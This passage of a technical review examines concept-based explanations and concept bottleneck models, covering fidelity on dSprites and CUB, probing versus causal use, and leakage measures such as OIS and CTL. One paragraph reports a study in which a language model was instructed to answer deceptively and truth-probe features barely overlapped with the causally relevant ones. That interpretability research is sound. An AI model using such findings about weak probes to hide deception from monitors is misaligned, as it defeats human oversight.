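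### Recovering shape and scale

They trained one dSprites network to predict the shape and a second to predict the combination of shape and scale, which has 3 × 6 = 18 possible values. To keep the experiment manageable, they used 36,864 images, taking every second position and every fifth orientation. The second network also classified every held-out image correctly.

By the same reasoning as for the shape network, the second network must have learned both shape and scale, so a good extraction method should find both. Kazhdan and colleagues also rate a method higher if it predicts the irrelevant factors badly.

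CME passed this test with concept labels for only 100 images. In both networks, it predicted the factors that the task needed with high accuracy and the others with low accuracy. Kazhdan and colleagues compared it with Net2Vec, an earlier method that reads concepts from a single convolutional layer after averaging the layer's activations over the whole image. Fidelity, the share of test images on which the extracted model agrees with the original network, was as follows:

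| Network to explain | CME | Net2Vec | Separately trained CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 100.0% | 24.5% | – |
| dSprites, shape and scale | 99.3% | 38.3% | – |
| CUB, species | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% |

Net2Vec's 24.5% is below chance. Each shape makes up a third of the images, so a model that always predicted "heart" would agree with the shape network about 33% of the time. Missing shape information could lower the score to 33% but not below it, so something else must have gone wrong. CME also had an advantage, since it could use the dense layers near the output, where the shapes separate more clearly. The comparison shows that CME works on these networks, but it doesn't show how much shape information the convolutional layers hold.

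The near-perfect fidelity also doesn't show that the explanation reproduces how the network works, because the dSprites networks never make mistakes. Any model that named every shape correctly would have 100% fidelity to them, even if it worked in a different way.

### The same method on birds

For the bird network, CME received concept labels for 15 photographs of each species, or 3,000 in total, about half of the official training set. Its fidelity was only 74.4%, hardly better than Net2Vec's. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that Net2Vec did nearly as well here partly because CUB's concepts are all yes-or-no, which suits Net2Vec, and partly because the last convolutional layer of such a deep network already holds high-level features.

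Kazhdan and colleagues used a sequentially trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) that Koh and colleagues had published. Surprisingly, it agreed with the bird network more often than CME did, although nobody had built it to imitate that network and CME had access to the network's hidden layers. Two good bird classifiers will agree on many easy photographs whether or not they work in the same way.

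CME copied some of the network's mistakes. It named the right species in 70.8% of photographs, so it and the network must have agreed on a wrong species in at least 3.6%. The CBM was right on 75.7% and must have agreed with the network on a wrong species in at least 1.8%.

### Where the concept errors fall

Scores for individual concepts don't show why the extracted bird model was so much worse than the dSprites ones. Averaged over the 112 concepts, CME's F1 score was 86.3% and the CBM's was 92%. F1 combines the share of "present" answers that are correct with the share of present concepts that the model finds. These averages don't show whether the errors fall on the same images or on different ones.

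Kazhdan and colleagues explain this with shape and scale. Suppose that a method predicts each of them correctly on 90% of images:

| How the errors fall | Both right | At least one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same images | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Independently | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| On different images | 80% | 20% | 0% |

If the label depends on both factors, a model that predicts it from these concepts may be limited to 80% accuracy, even though each concept is right 90% of the time. The effect grows with the number of concepts. If 112 concepts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right for a given image is

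$$0.95^{112} \approx 0.003,$$

or about 0.3%.

Their measure, misprediction overlap (MPO), is the share of images with at least $m$ wrong concepts. If $e_i$ is the number of wrong concepts for image $i$ and there are $n$ images, then

$$\text{MPO}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[e_i \geq m]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The last two columns of the table are MPO(1) and MPO(2). A lower score is better.

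On CUB, CME's MPO(4) was 0.25, so a quarter of the photographs had four or more wrong concepts. Koh and colleagues' concept networks got 3.4% of the labels wrong, and independent errors at that rate would give about 53% of photographs at least four wrong concepts. CME probably had a higher error rate, because its F1 score was lower than the CBM's, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few photographs. Blurred photographs would produce this pattern, and so would mistaking one species for another, because the class-level labels of two species usually differ in several concepts at once.

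Kazhdan and colleagues counted all 112 bird concepts as relevant because they had no rule for leaving any out. Nobody knows which errors about a sparrow, for example, are harmless. With dSprites, one can count only the factors that decide the label. If a network classifies shapes, an error about the position of a heart is harmless.

### Is the missing information absent from the photographs?

Kazhdan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the species from the class-level labels instead of from predicted concepts. It was 96.4% accurate, and the 32 concepts with the largest weights were enough to exceed 96%. They also replaced the predictions for those 32 concepts with the labels, starting with the most important, and refitted the label predictor each time. Accuracy rose a lot for both CME and the CBM.

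Because the CBM had learned directly from the concept labels and still gained from the corrections, they draw the strong conclusion that the necessary concept information is "not learnable from the data". On their account, the bird network reaches 82.7% accuracy by relying on something other than the concepts, so no extracted concept model can copy it well.

A trained CBM shows only that a network can learn at least as much about the concepts as the CBM did. A different architecture or more training images might do better, so the CBM does not establish the upper bound that the argument relies on.

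A less interesting explanation for the 96.4% is also possible: class-level labels encode the species. Every photograph of a species gives the logistic regression the same input, so the regression gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. An accuracy of 96.4% therefore means that it identified about 193 of the 200 species. Eight yes-or-no concepts could in principle distinguish 256 species, so it isn't remarkable that 32 were enough. Correcting a concept with a class-level label gives the model information about the species, even if the concept isn't visible in the photograph.

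The bird network can be split into a concept step and a label step, so Kazhdan and colleagues' claim that it can't is also wrong. They call a network "concept-decomposable" if a pair of functions like CME's $p$ and $q$ can approximate it well. Such a pair is easy to construct for CUB. $p$ can take the species that the network outputs and look up its 112 class-level labels, and $q$ can look up the species that has those labels. Since the labels very nearly determine the species, the pair would agree with the network on almost every photograph.

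This would be a bad explanation, because the concepts are derived from the answer instead of being used to reach it, but it satisfies the definition. CME's fidelity of 74.4% therefore reflects the probes it used as much as the network, and even a fidelity of 99% would not have shown that the network recognises birds by their attributes.

### Decodable and used

The dSprites results have a milder form of the same problem. The label that the shape network predicts is itself the concept, so any method that can access the layers near the output should find the concept there.

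The network for shape and scale looks like a harder test, but it could have learned 18 separate templates, such as "smallest heart" and "largest square", without ever working out the shape on its own. A probe could still predict the shape almost perfectly by adding up the evidence for the six heart templates and comparing the total with those for squares and ellipses. The extracted model would then combine shape and scale in two steps that the network never took. From the labelling rule, we can learn what information is sufficient for the label, but not how the network computes it.

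A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from the network's activations, and it is used if changing that information inside the network changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never access. To test for use in the dSprites network, one could alter the activations to encode a square instead of a heart, leave the scale unchanged, and check whether the answer changes from "largest heart" to "largest square". The corrections in the CME experiments changed the concept values given to the extracted label predictor, not the activations of the original network.

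Image networks often contain information they don't use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently and trained networks to name one of the three. Linear probes could still predict the other two better than chance. Some of this information was there before training, since a probe could read the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. Training weakened the information about the irrelevant properties but didn't remove it.

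This casts doubt on the other half of the dSprites test, which counts low accuracy on irrelevant factors as success. A network that has learned shape may well retain some information about position. CME also had only 100 labelled images, or about six for each of the 16 horizontal positions. Its classifiers may have failed to predict position because they had too few examples, rather than because the information was missing.

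Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two properties always occurred together. When shape and colour both determined the label, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately. In one of the networks, shape was harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training. Knowing the rule does not help here, because "name the shape" and "name the colour" give the same labels. The dSprites grid avoids this problem by including every combination of factors.

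More direct evidence comes from language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues went further by changing the activations. They told a language model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and broke its activations down into thousands of features. They compared the features that a truth probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were the same.

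Removing the shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller when averaged over five repetitions, at 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. Still, the features a probe uses are a poor guide to those that affect the answers.

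Synthetic images allow a similar check for vision. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red and green rectangles, and controls how closely each feature is associated with the label. The researchers compared the importance their method gave each concept with the concept's measured causal effect. This tests the explanation against the model's behaviour instead of assuming that the model follows the labelling rule. Even in these drawings, the choice of concept name mattered for striped and solid shapes, where the expected names were not significantly important but "bars" and "cube" were.

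### When the label depends less on the concepts

A concept can also be used without being easy to decode. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, gave CME three dSprites tasks that depend less and less on the exact values of the concepts:

- Name the shape.
- Say whether the shape is a heart.
- Say whether exactly one of two things is true: the shape is a heart, or its scale is one of the three largest.

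The extracted models were accurate on all three tasks. Their concept accuracy, however, fell from each task to the next.

To recognise hearts, a network doesn't need to tell squares from ellipses. If it keeps only whether the shape is a heart, a probe has to guess between squares and ellipses, and its best possible shape accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%. In the last task, turning a heart into a square always changes the right answer, so the network has to use the shape. But half of the hearts are large and half are small, so half of them get the answer "yes", and the same is true of the other shapes. The answer alone therefore contains no information about the shape, and a probe that reads only the final output would find none.

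Kazhdan and colleagues count the falling concept accuracy as a weakness of CME. It is a weakness if the aim is to label images with little effort, but it may be a strength if the aim is to explain the network, because an explanation should not include a distinction between squares and ellipses that the network has discarded.

They also compared CBMs with a disentanglement method, related to the β-VAE, that learns from pairs of images differing in only a few factors. Both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to reach an average concept accuracy above 60%. CME used 500 labelled images, roughly 1%, but it can only find what the original network retains. Orientation probably lowered the averages, because keeping every fifth orientation doesn't remove the shapes' symmetries. If the original steps are exactly 9°, the best possible orientation accuracy is still 58%.

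The disentanglement method had a further problem, which Kazhdan and colleagues call "loudness". They chose four horizontal and four vertical positions, either ten steps apart or adjacent. Both versions had the same number of values, but moving a shape by ten steps changes far more pixels. When the positions were far apart, the method learned the remaining three factors much less well. It is trained to redraw the image accurately, and drawing a shape in the wrong place increases the error more than getting its size slightly wrong. The spacing affected the CBMs much less. Independent factors are therefore not equally easy to learn, even when they play the same role in determining the labels.

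### Sudoku boards with a known rule

Newer benchmarks let researchers choose what the images contain as well as the task. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses images made up of 16 invented patterns, four of which appear in none of the labelling rules. An explanation that cites one of those four is suspect, although it could still be faithful to a network that had learned an accidental correlation in the training data.

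Skirzyński and colleagues built two benchmarks in which the experimenter also controls the quality of the labels and the list of concepts. In one, models check images of completed Sudoku boards. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks must contain every digit once. These 27 conditions are the concepts, and a board is valid only if all of them hold. A model may leave a board to a human when its confidence is low, but it must classify 99% of the remaining boards correctly.

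At high resolution, an ordinary network decided only 2.6% of the boards under this requirement, while a CBM decided 79.8%. Skirzyński and colleagues think splitting the problem into 27 conditions and a rule makes it easier to learn. They expect similar results for checking documents, where many conditions must also hold at once, but warn that the exact figures may be too optimistic for real data.

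The boards also show how small concept errors add up:

| Resolution | Concept accuracy | Boards with a wrong concept | If errors were independent | Boards the CBM decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels per cell | 97.5% | 25% | 50% | 79.8% |
| 10 pixels per cell | 92.3% | 59% | 89% | 58.8% |

The errors cluster, as they did on CUB, but here the reason is known. A misread digit can affect its row, column and block at the same time.

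A CBM can fail to follow the simple validity rule even when it has the right concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues gave the label predictor the true values of all 27 concepts, and it still assigned boards with two broken conditions an 89% probability of being valid. About 42% of the boards that the CBM had left to a human at high resolution remained undecided. The label predictor is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence. It probably failed because it needs large weights to reject a board for one or two broken conditions, and the training penalised large weights.

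Writing the rule into the model solves this and also protects the model from incorrect labels. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, the ordinary network lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy and a CBM with a learned label predictor lost about five. A CBM with the built-in rule lost no accuracy, because it doesn't learn the rule from the labels. Doing the same for CUB would require working out the rule first.

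### Robots with a missing concept

The other benchmark contains the fictional robots, which come in two types called Glorps and Drents. Body parts add to or subtract from a score $s$:

$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears})$$
$$\qquad + 8\,(\text{pointy feet}) - 3\,(\text{knees}) - 2\,(\text{elbows}) - 16.5$$

Each name in the formula stands for 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is $1/(1+e^{-4.2s})$.

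A robot with a closed mouth, a round head, pointy feet and none of the other features scores 6 + 6 + 8 − 16.5 = 3.5, so it's almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees lowers the score to 0.5 and the probability that it's a Glorp to 89%. Adding elbows as well lowers the score to −1.5, so the robot is almost certainly a Drent. A model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

An ordinary network reached 88%. The CBM's accuracy depended on its list of concepts:

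| Concepts | Before corrections | With all uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the rule, except elbows | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| As an annotator might list them from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |

The annotator's list names only the six foot shapes that occur in training. For the 40% of test robots with other feet, every foot concept is correctly "absent", so the concepts give the CBM no information about whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. On CUB, researchers could see that a model still made mistakes after correction, but they would have to guess which concept was missing.

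None of the three more elaborate models that Skirzyński and colleagues tested beat the ordinary network, each for a different reason. These models might have got around the gap because they pass on information from the image besides the listed concepts. The CEM's vectors contained the missing foot shape, but the model made little use of it. ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, gained little from corrections to concepts that it couldn't detect, because its representations of "present" and "absent" were almost the same. ECBM, which learns to detect concepts and predict labels together, became eight percentage points more accurate when it no longer had to learn the incomplete concepts.

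Knees mattered more than their small weight suggests because the CBM detected them no better than chance in images only 32 pixels wide. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert with corrections from a language model, both of which were right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect ones, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model was guessing about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping their answers about knees also swapped their results. Average concept accuracy is misleading here, much as it is on CUB, because it doesn't show which concepts the errors affect.

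A reasonable-looking restriction on the model caused similar damage. Someone who didn't know the rule might see knees on both types of robot and forbid the label predictor from treating them as evidence against a Glorp. This lowered training accuracy by only 1.5 points and improved accuracy before any corrections, because the model stopped relying on a bad detector. But it reduced the gain from correcting every concept from about eight points to one or two. Without the true weights, nobody would have had reason to suspect the restriction.

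The drawing program determined the concept labels for all of these robots. Skirzyński and colleagues also had language and image models choose or label the concepts, as many researchers now do to save money. In those tests, correcting the concepts made nearly every model less accurate, which they attribute to leakage.

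## Do concept scores carry more information than their concepts?

Skirzyński and colleagues blamed leakage when correcting concepts made their models worse. Leakage is possible because a score can hold more information than the concept it names. A shape is either a heart or not, but a model can score one heart 0.93 and another 0.97. Concept accuracy counts both scores as "yes". But if small hearts get 0.93 and large ones get 0.97, the "heart" score also encodes scale, and the label predictor can learn to use that information.

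### Telling odd from even with two useless concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily concept scores can carry more information than their concepts. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The correct answer to both concept questions was always "no", so the concepts were no help, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

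Training was sequential, so the concept network was trained without the odd-or-even labels and was not rewarded for encoding them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability a classifier outputs depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". For example, a nine might get 0.002 and a zero 0.0001. The scores therefore preserve some information about where the images lie relative to one another. The "four" score was strongly correlated (−0.72) with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

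Even meaningless concepts work. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of pixel values in two with a random flat boundary and labelled every image on one side "true". They repeated this up to 100 times and again predicted whether a digit was even:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

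A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. With 100 scores, most of the useful information in the image had passed through meaningless concepts. High task accuracy in a model with many concept scores is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter for the task.

Joint training makes leakage worse, especially when a concept is missing. In another experiment, each example had three independent hidden numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The model had only two concepts, "$x$ is positive" and "$y$ is positive". Half the time $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, which settles the label. Otherwise the label depends on $z$, and one can only guess. The best possible accuracy from the two concepts is therefore

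$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit on accuracy at about 83%, which is too high. Their network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached 75%, but a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) exceeded 90%, so its two scores must have contained information about $z$.

The two scores each predicted the sign of $z$ with an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a random example with a concept gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Giving the model a spare unnamed unit, in the hope that it would take over the missing concept, didn't solve the problem. The unit didn't reliably learn $z$, and the two named scores still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7.

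### Independent factors and correlated attributes

An AUC above 0.5 indicates leakage here only because the three signs are independent. The factors in the full dSprites dataset are also independent, so knowing a sprite's shape doesn't help predict its scale. Most disentanglement measures rely on this independence, which is reasonable for dSprites.

It's not reasonable for CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, looked at the ten CUB concepts that are most informative about the species and found strong correlations among them. Many of these correlations are simply facts about birds. Suppose that 40 of the 200 species have black wings, 40 have black backs and 30 have both. A flawless detector of black wings then finds 30 of the 40 black-backed species and correctly rules out 150 of the other 160. As a predictor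 of "black back", its AUC is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{40} + \frac{150}{160}\right) \approx 0.84$$

A disentanglement measure would count this against the detector. But the detector could only become less informative about backs by getting some wings wrong.

### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compare the scores with the true labels instead of with independence. For each pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, they train a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the score for concept $i$. The AUCs of these networks form a matrix, $\pi(\text{learned})$. They then do the same with the true value of concept $i$ in place of its score, which gives $\pi(\text{true})$. With $k$ concepts, the oracle impurity score (OIS) is

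$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\text{learned}) - \pi(\text{true}) \rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factor $2/k$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a model has two independent concepts, shape and scale:

$$\pi(\text{true}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \pi(\text{learned}) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

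Each score predicts its own concept well. But the shape score also predicts scale with an AUC of 0.8, where the true shape would give 0.5. The differences are −0.05, 0.3, 0 and −0.05, so

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{2}\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025} \approx 0.31$$

Nearly all of this comes from the leak. In the bird example, both matrices would contain 0.84 for wings and backs, and the OIS would be 0.

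But a high OIS doesn't always mean leakage, because squaring removes the sign of each difference. Suppose both scores predict their own concept with an AUC of only 0.7 and reveal nothing about the other concept. The OIS is then 0.42, which is worse than in the leaking model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intend the score to cover both missing and surplus information, so one has to look at the matrix to see which of them raised it.

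A leak can also have little effect on the OIS when there are many concepts. With 112 concepts, as on CUB, the matrix has 12,544 entries. If only one of them were off by 0.3, the OIS would be about 0.005.

Information can also be spread over several scores. For example, two scores may each seem unrelated to scale but predict it together, if both are high or both low whenever the shape is large. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score (NIS) for such cases. For each concept, they set aside the scores whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold and test how well the remaining scores predict it. They then average the AUCs over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A result near 0.5 means the remaining scores contain no information about the concept, and a result of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

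To check both measures, they made up scores for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, a present concept gets a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one gets a random score between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, they cut each of these ranges into 16 slices, one for every combination of the other four concepts. A score of 0.951 then means "present, and the other four are all absent", so a single score reveals all five concepts. They compared their measures with four from disentanglement research:

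| Measure | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| MIG (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| R⁴ (higher is better) | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The four older measures hardly distinguish the two versions, so they can miss a leak or indicate one that isn't there. The NIS does worse than the OIS. It doesn't subtract the correlations among the true concepts, which helps explain why even the pure scores got 66%.

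### dSprites with dependent factors

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a version of dSprites in which they could control how strongly the factors depend on one another. It has five yes-or-no concepts:

- The shape is a square or an ellipse, not a heart.
- The scale is one of the three smallest.
- The orientation is in the first half of a full turn.
- The horizontal position is in the first half of its range.
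- The vertical position is in the first half of its range.

There are eight labels. For squares and ellipses, the label depends on scale and horizontal position, and for hearts it depends on orientation and vertical position. The concepts therefore determine the label completely.

A setting from 0 to 4 controls how much the factors depend on each other. At 0, all the factors are independent. At 1, each shape can appear at only a random half of the scales, so squares might get scales 1, 2 and 4 while hearts get 2, 5 and 6. At 2, each scale also allows only half of the orientations, and settings 3 and 4 each restrict the next factor in the same way. The researchers remove other images so that every version has about 32,000.

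They compared methods at the two extremes, with no dependence among the factors and with the strongest. CBMs had the purest scores in both cases, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. A change in ranking would have been a problem for the OIS. More surprisingly, concept labels did not guarantee purity. Concept whitening, which uses these labels to align parts of a network with concepts while removing correlations between those parts, was at least as impure as some methods that never receive concept labels.

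In a further experiment, 75% of the training images had a misleading cue, a grey background whose shade depended on the label. On ordinary images with black backgrounds, a CBM trained this way recognised the concepts about as well as one trained without the cue. But it was much worse at predicting the label, although the label follows from the concepts alone. The label predictor receives only the concept scores, so those scores must have carried information about the background shade. Both the OIS and the NIS were higher for this model, reflecting a problem that concept accuracy did not show.

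Leakage also affected how well corrections worked. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a CBM whose scores are probabilities with one that uses logits, which can be any number. The two were similarly accurate, but replacing random concepts with their true values improved the probability model and made the logit model much worse. The logit model also had higher OIS and NIS. Because no single logit value means "true", they used a value near the top of the logit's usual range, which could itself have caused the harm. They therefore compared two logit models that differed only in the size of the label predictor. Corrections helped the model with the larger predictor and harmed the other, which again had more impure scores.

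### Measuring leakage in bits

The OIS only concerns information about other concepts, but a score can also contain information about the label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the two separately. They use the entropy $H(y)$, which is the uncertainty about $y$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(c, y)$, which is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know $c$. For concept $i$ with true value $c_i$ and score $\hat{c}_i$, concepts-task leakage is

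$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the example with three hidden numbers, the label is as likely to be "yes" as "no", so its entropy is 1 bit. If $x$ is positive, the label is "yes" three quarters of the time, and knowing the sign of $x$ removes 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the label. A score for "$x$ is positive" can therefore contain 0.19 bits of information about the label without leaking. If the score determined the label, the CTL would be 0.81.

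Interconcept leakage compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. To put the two on the same scale, Parisini and colleagues divide the mutual information of any two quantities $a$ and $b$ by the geometric mean of their entropies:

$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The leakage between concepts $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

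Both measures average over all concepts. Negative differences count as 0, so a detector that is only inaccurate doesn't appear to leak information, as it can with the OIS. But if a score loses information about its own concept and gains other information about the label, the two changes may cancel out.

Parisini and colleagues found two CBMs with nearly the same scores on the usual measures for the independent version of dSprites. Concept accuracy was 99.3% for the first and 99.2% for the second, and task accuracy was 96.5% for both. When given the true concepts, the first model's label predictor did as well as one trained on true concepts, while the second's fell 13.9 percentage points short. The second model also had clearly higher CTL and ICL. The OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to distinguish the two models.

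The 99.3% accuracy is also evidence of how far apart the orientations in dSprites are. If the steps were exactly 9°, every square and ellipse in the first half of a turn would look identical to one in the second half. Accuracy on the orientation concept would then be at most two thirds, and the average over the five concepts at most 93.3%. If Parisini and colleagues averaged over the same five concepts, the steps must be about 9.23°, and the networks must have learned to distinguish the halves by a few edge pixels, which would make their orientation scores accurate but not grounded.

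They then trained many CBMs and measured how closely each leakage score was correlated with the accuracy lost in this way:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, independent factors | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongest dependence | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The CTL had the highest correlation of the three measures on CUB and on both versions of dSprites, and it beat the OIS on all eight datasets tested. The paper claims that the ICL also beat the OIS on all eight, but the ICL did slightly worse on three of them, including both versions of dSprites. On CUB, the OIS's correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

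Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy is an imperfect standard. A model that loses accuracy when given the true concepts has leaked, but it may have leaked even if its accuracy holds up, and a measure that matched this standard perfectly would miss the same leaks.

Parisini and colleagues also tested the measures on hard CBMs, which round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. The CTL and ICL were close to 0, as they should be, but the OIS was about as high as for some models that leak badly. A hard CBM's mistakes can still contain information, so their claim that it cannot leak by definition is not quite right. For example, if a model wrongly answers "heart" mainly for large squares, that answer gives some information about scale. A model that is rarely wrong can leak little information this way.

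### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues found that raising the concept weight $\lambda$ in joint training reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that training deteriorates above a weight of about 10. Logits leaked more than probabilities because they can carry more extra information.

Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. On CUB, the accuracy of a label predictor given true concept values fell from 100% to 83.6% when a large part of the concept list was removed. A jointly trained model can recover some of that accuracy by encoding the missing information in the scores for the remaining concepts. Leakage also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label predictor was linear but the rule from concepts to labels was not. A complete list of concepts can therefore still produce leakage, because the scores make up for what the label predictor can't compute.

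Concept embedding models (CEMs) can carry far more extra information because they represent each concept by a vector. In CEMs, task accuracy rose with the amount of information about the label in the vectors and showed no connection with concept accuracy. Removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts leaves a CEM's task accuracy almost unchanged. A higher concept weight removes leakage from a CEM's scores, but the vectors, which the CEM uses to predict the label, then contain more information about other concepts.

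Parisini and colleagues also describe a form of leakage that comes from correcting concepts during training. A CEM in training often receives a concept's true value, which selects one of that concept's two vectors. The network can learn to put more information about the label into the vector that matches the truth than into the other. Correcting "black crown" would then also add information about the species that has nothing to do with crowns. They found this leakage on CUB but not on dSprites, so a study that used only dSprites would have missed it.

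### A low leakage score can be misleading

In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot benchmark, a model that predicts the robot's type from the image and ignores its concepts has a leakage score near zero. This is expected because the CTL, ICL and OIS measure only the concept scores. If a model's concept scores equal the true labels, all three are 0, whether or not the scores affect the output. A model that ignores its concepts can therefore have no leakage even though an explanation based on them is completely unfaithful.

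The measures also don't detect what a score is based on. In the two-species example, the "red wing" score measured the head but matched the label on all 200 photographs. It contains exactly as much information about the species as the true concept does, so the CTL is 0. On CUB, a model that recognises the species and looks up that species' class-level labels would also appear free of leakage.

The choice of reference labels also matters. Researchers without concept labels now often get them from vision-language models, which connect images with text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of CBM on such labels and compared them with human annotations on three datasets. The labels from vision-language models sometimes differed considerably from the human ones, even when experts had written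 the concept descriptions. The CBMs often predicted the right task label from poor concepts. Comparing a CBM's concept scores with the labels it was trained on would hide this problem, because those labels may be wrong.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage with a method similar to the experiment with fours and fives. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. Then they predict the label from the first concept, from the first two, and so on, once with the concepts' true values and once with the model's scores. If the scores for nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label much better than the true values do, the scores must contain information beyond those concepts. In one illustration, a "young" score helps a model recognise men because it also encodes the name of a basketball team.

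### The case for some leakage

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), although he helped develop the OIS. He also helped design the CEM, which leaks on purpose. He argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. He judges leakage by whether the extra information gets in the way of corrections.

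He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that we can divide the representation of each concept into a part that a correction changes, $\bar{C}_i$, and a remainder, $R_i$. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the label, $C$ the true concepts and $R$ all the remainders together. The first condition is sufficiency:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

This means the remainders contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts. In the example with three hidden numbers, they would have to contain the sign of $z$.

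The second condition is localization:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $\hat{C}_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ are the representations and the true values of all the other concepts. Under this condition, what a concept contributes to the label is in the part of its representation that a correction changes. If the sign of $x$ were also stored in a remainder, the label predictor could still use the old value after a correction.

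To test the argument, Espinosa Zarlenga used a reduced version of CUB. He kept 7 of the 28 questions at random, which left 22 of the 112 concepts, and compared two models:

| Model | Task accuracy | Average AUC for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained CBM | 47.6% | 93.9% |
| Hybrid CBM with 500 extra numbers | 73.3% | 93.7% |

The hybrid CBM passes 500 unnamed numbers to the label predictor alongside the 22 concept scores. It recognises the concepts about equally well but is almost 26 percentage points more accurate. With several concepts corrected, it is also more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 corrected.

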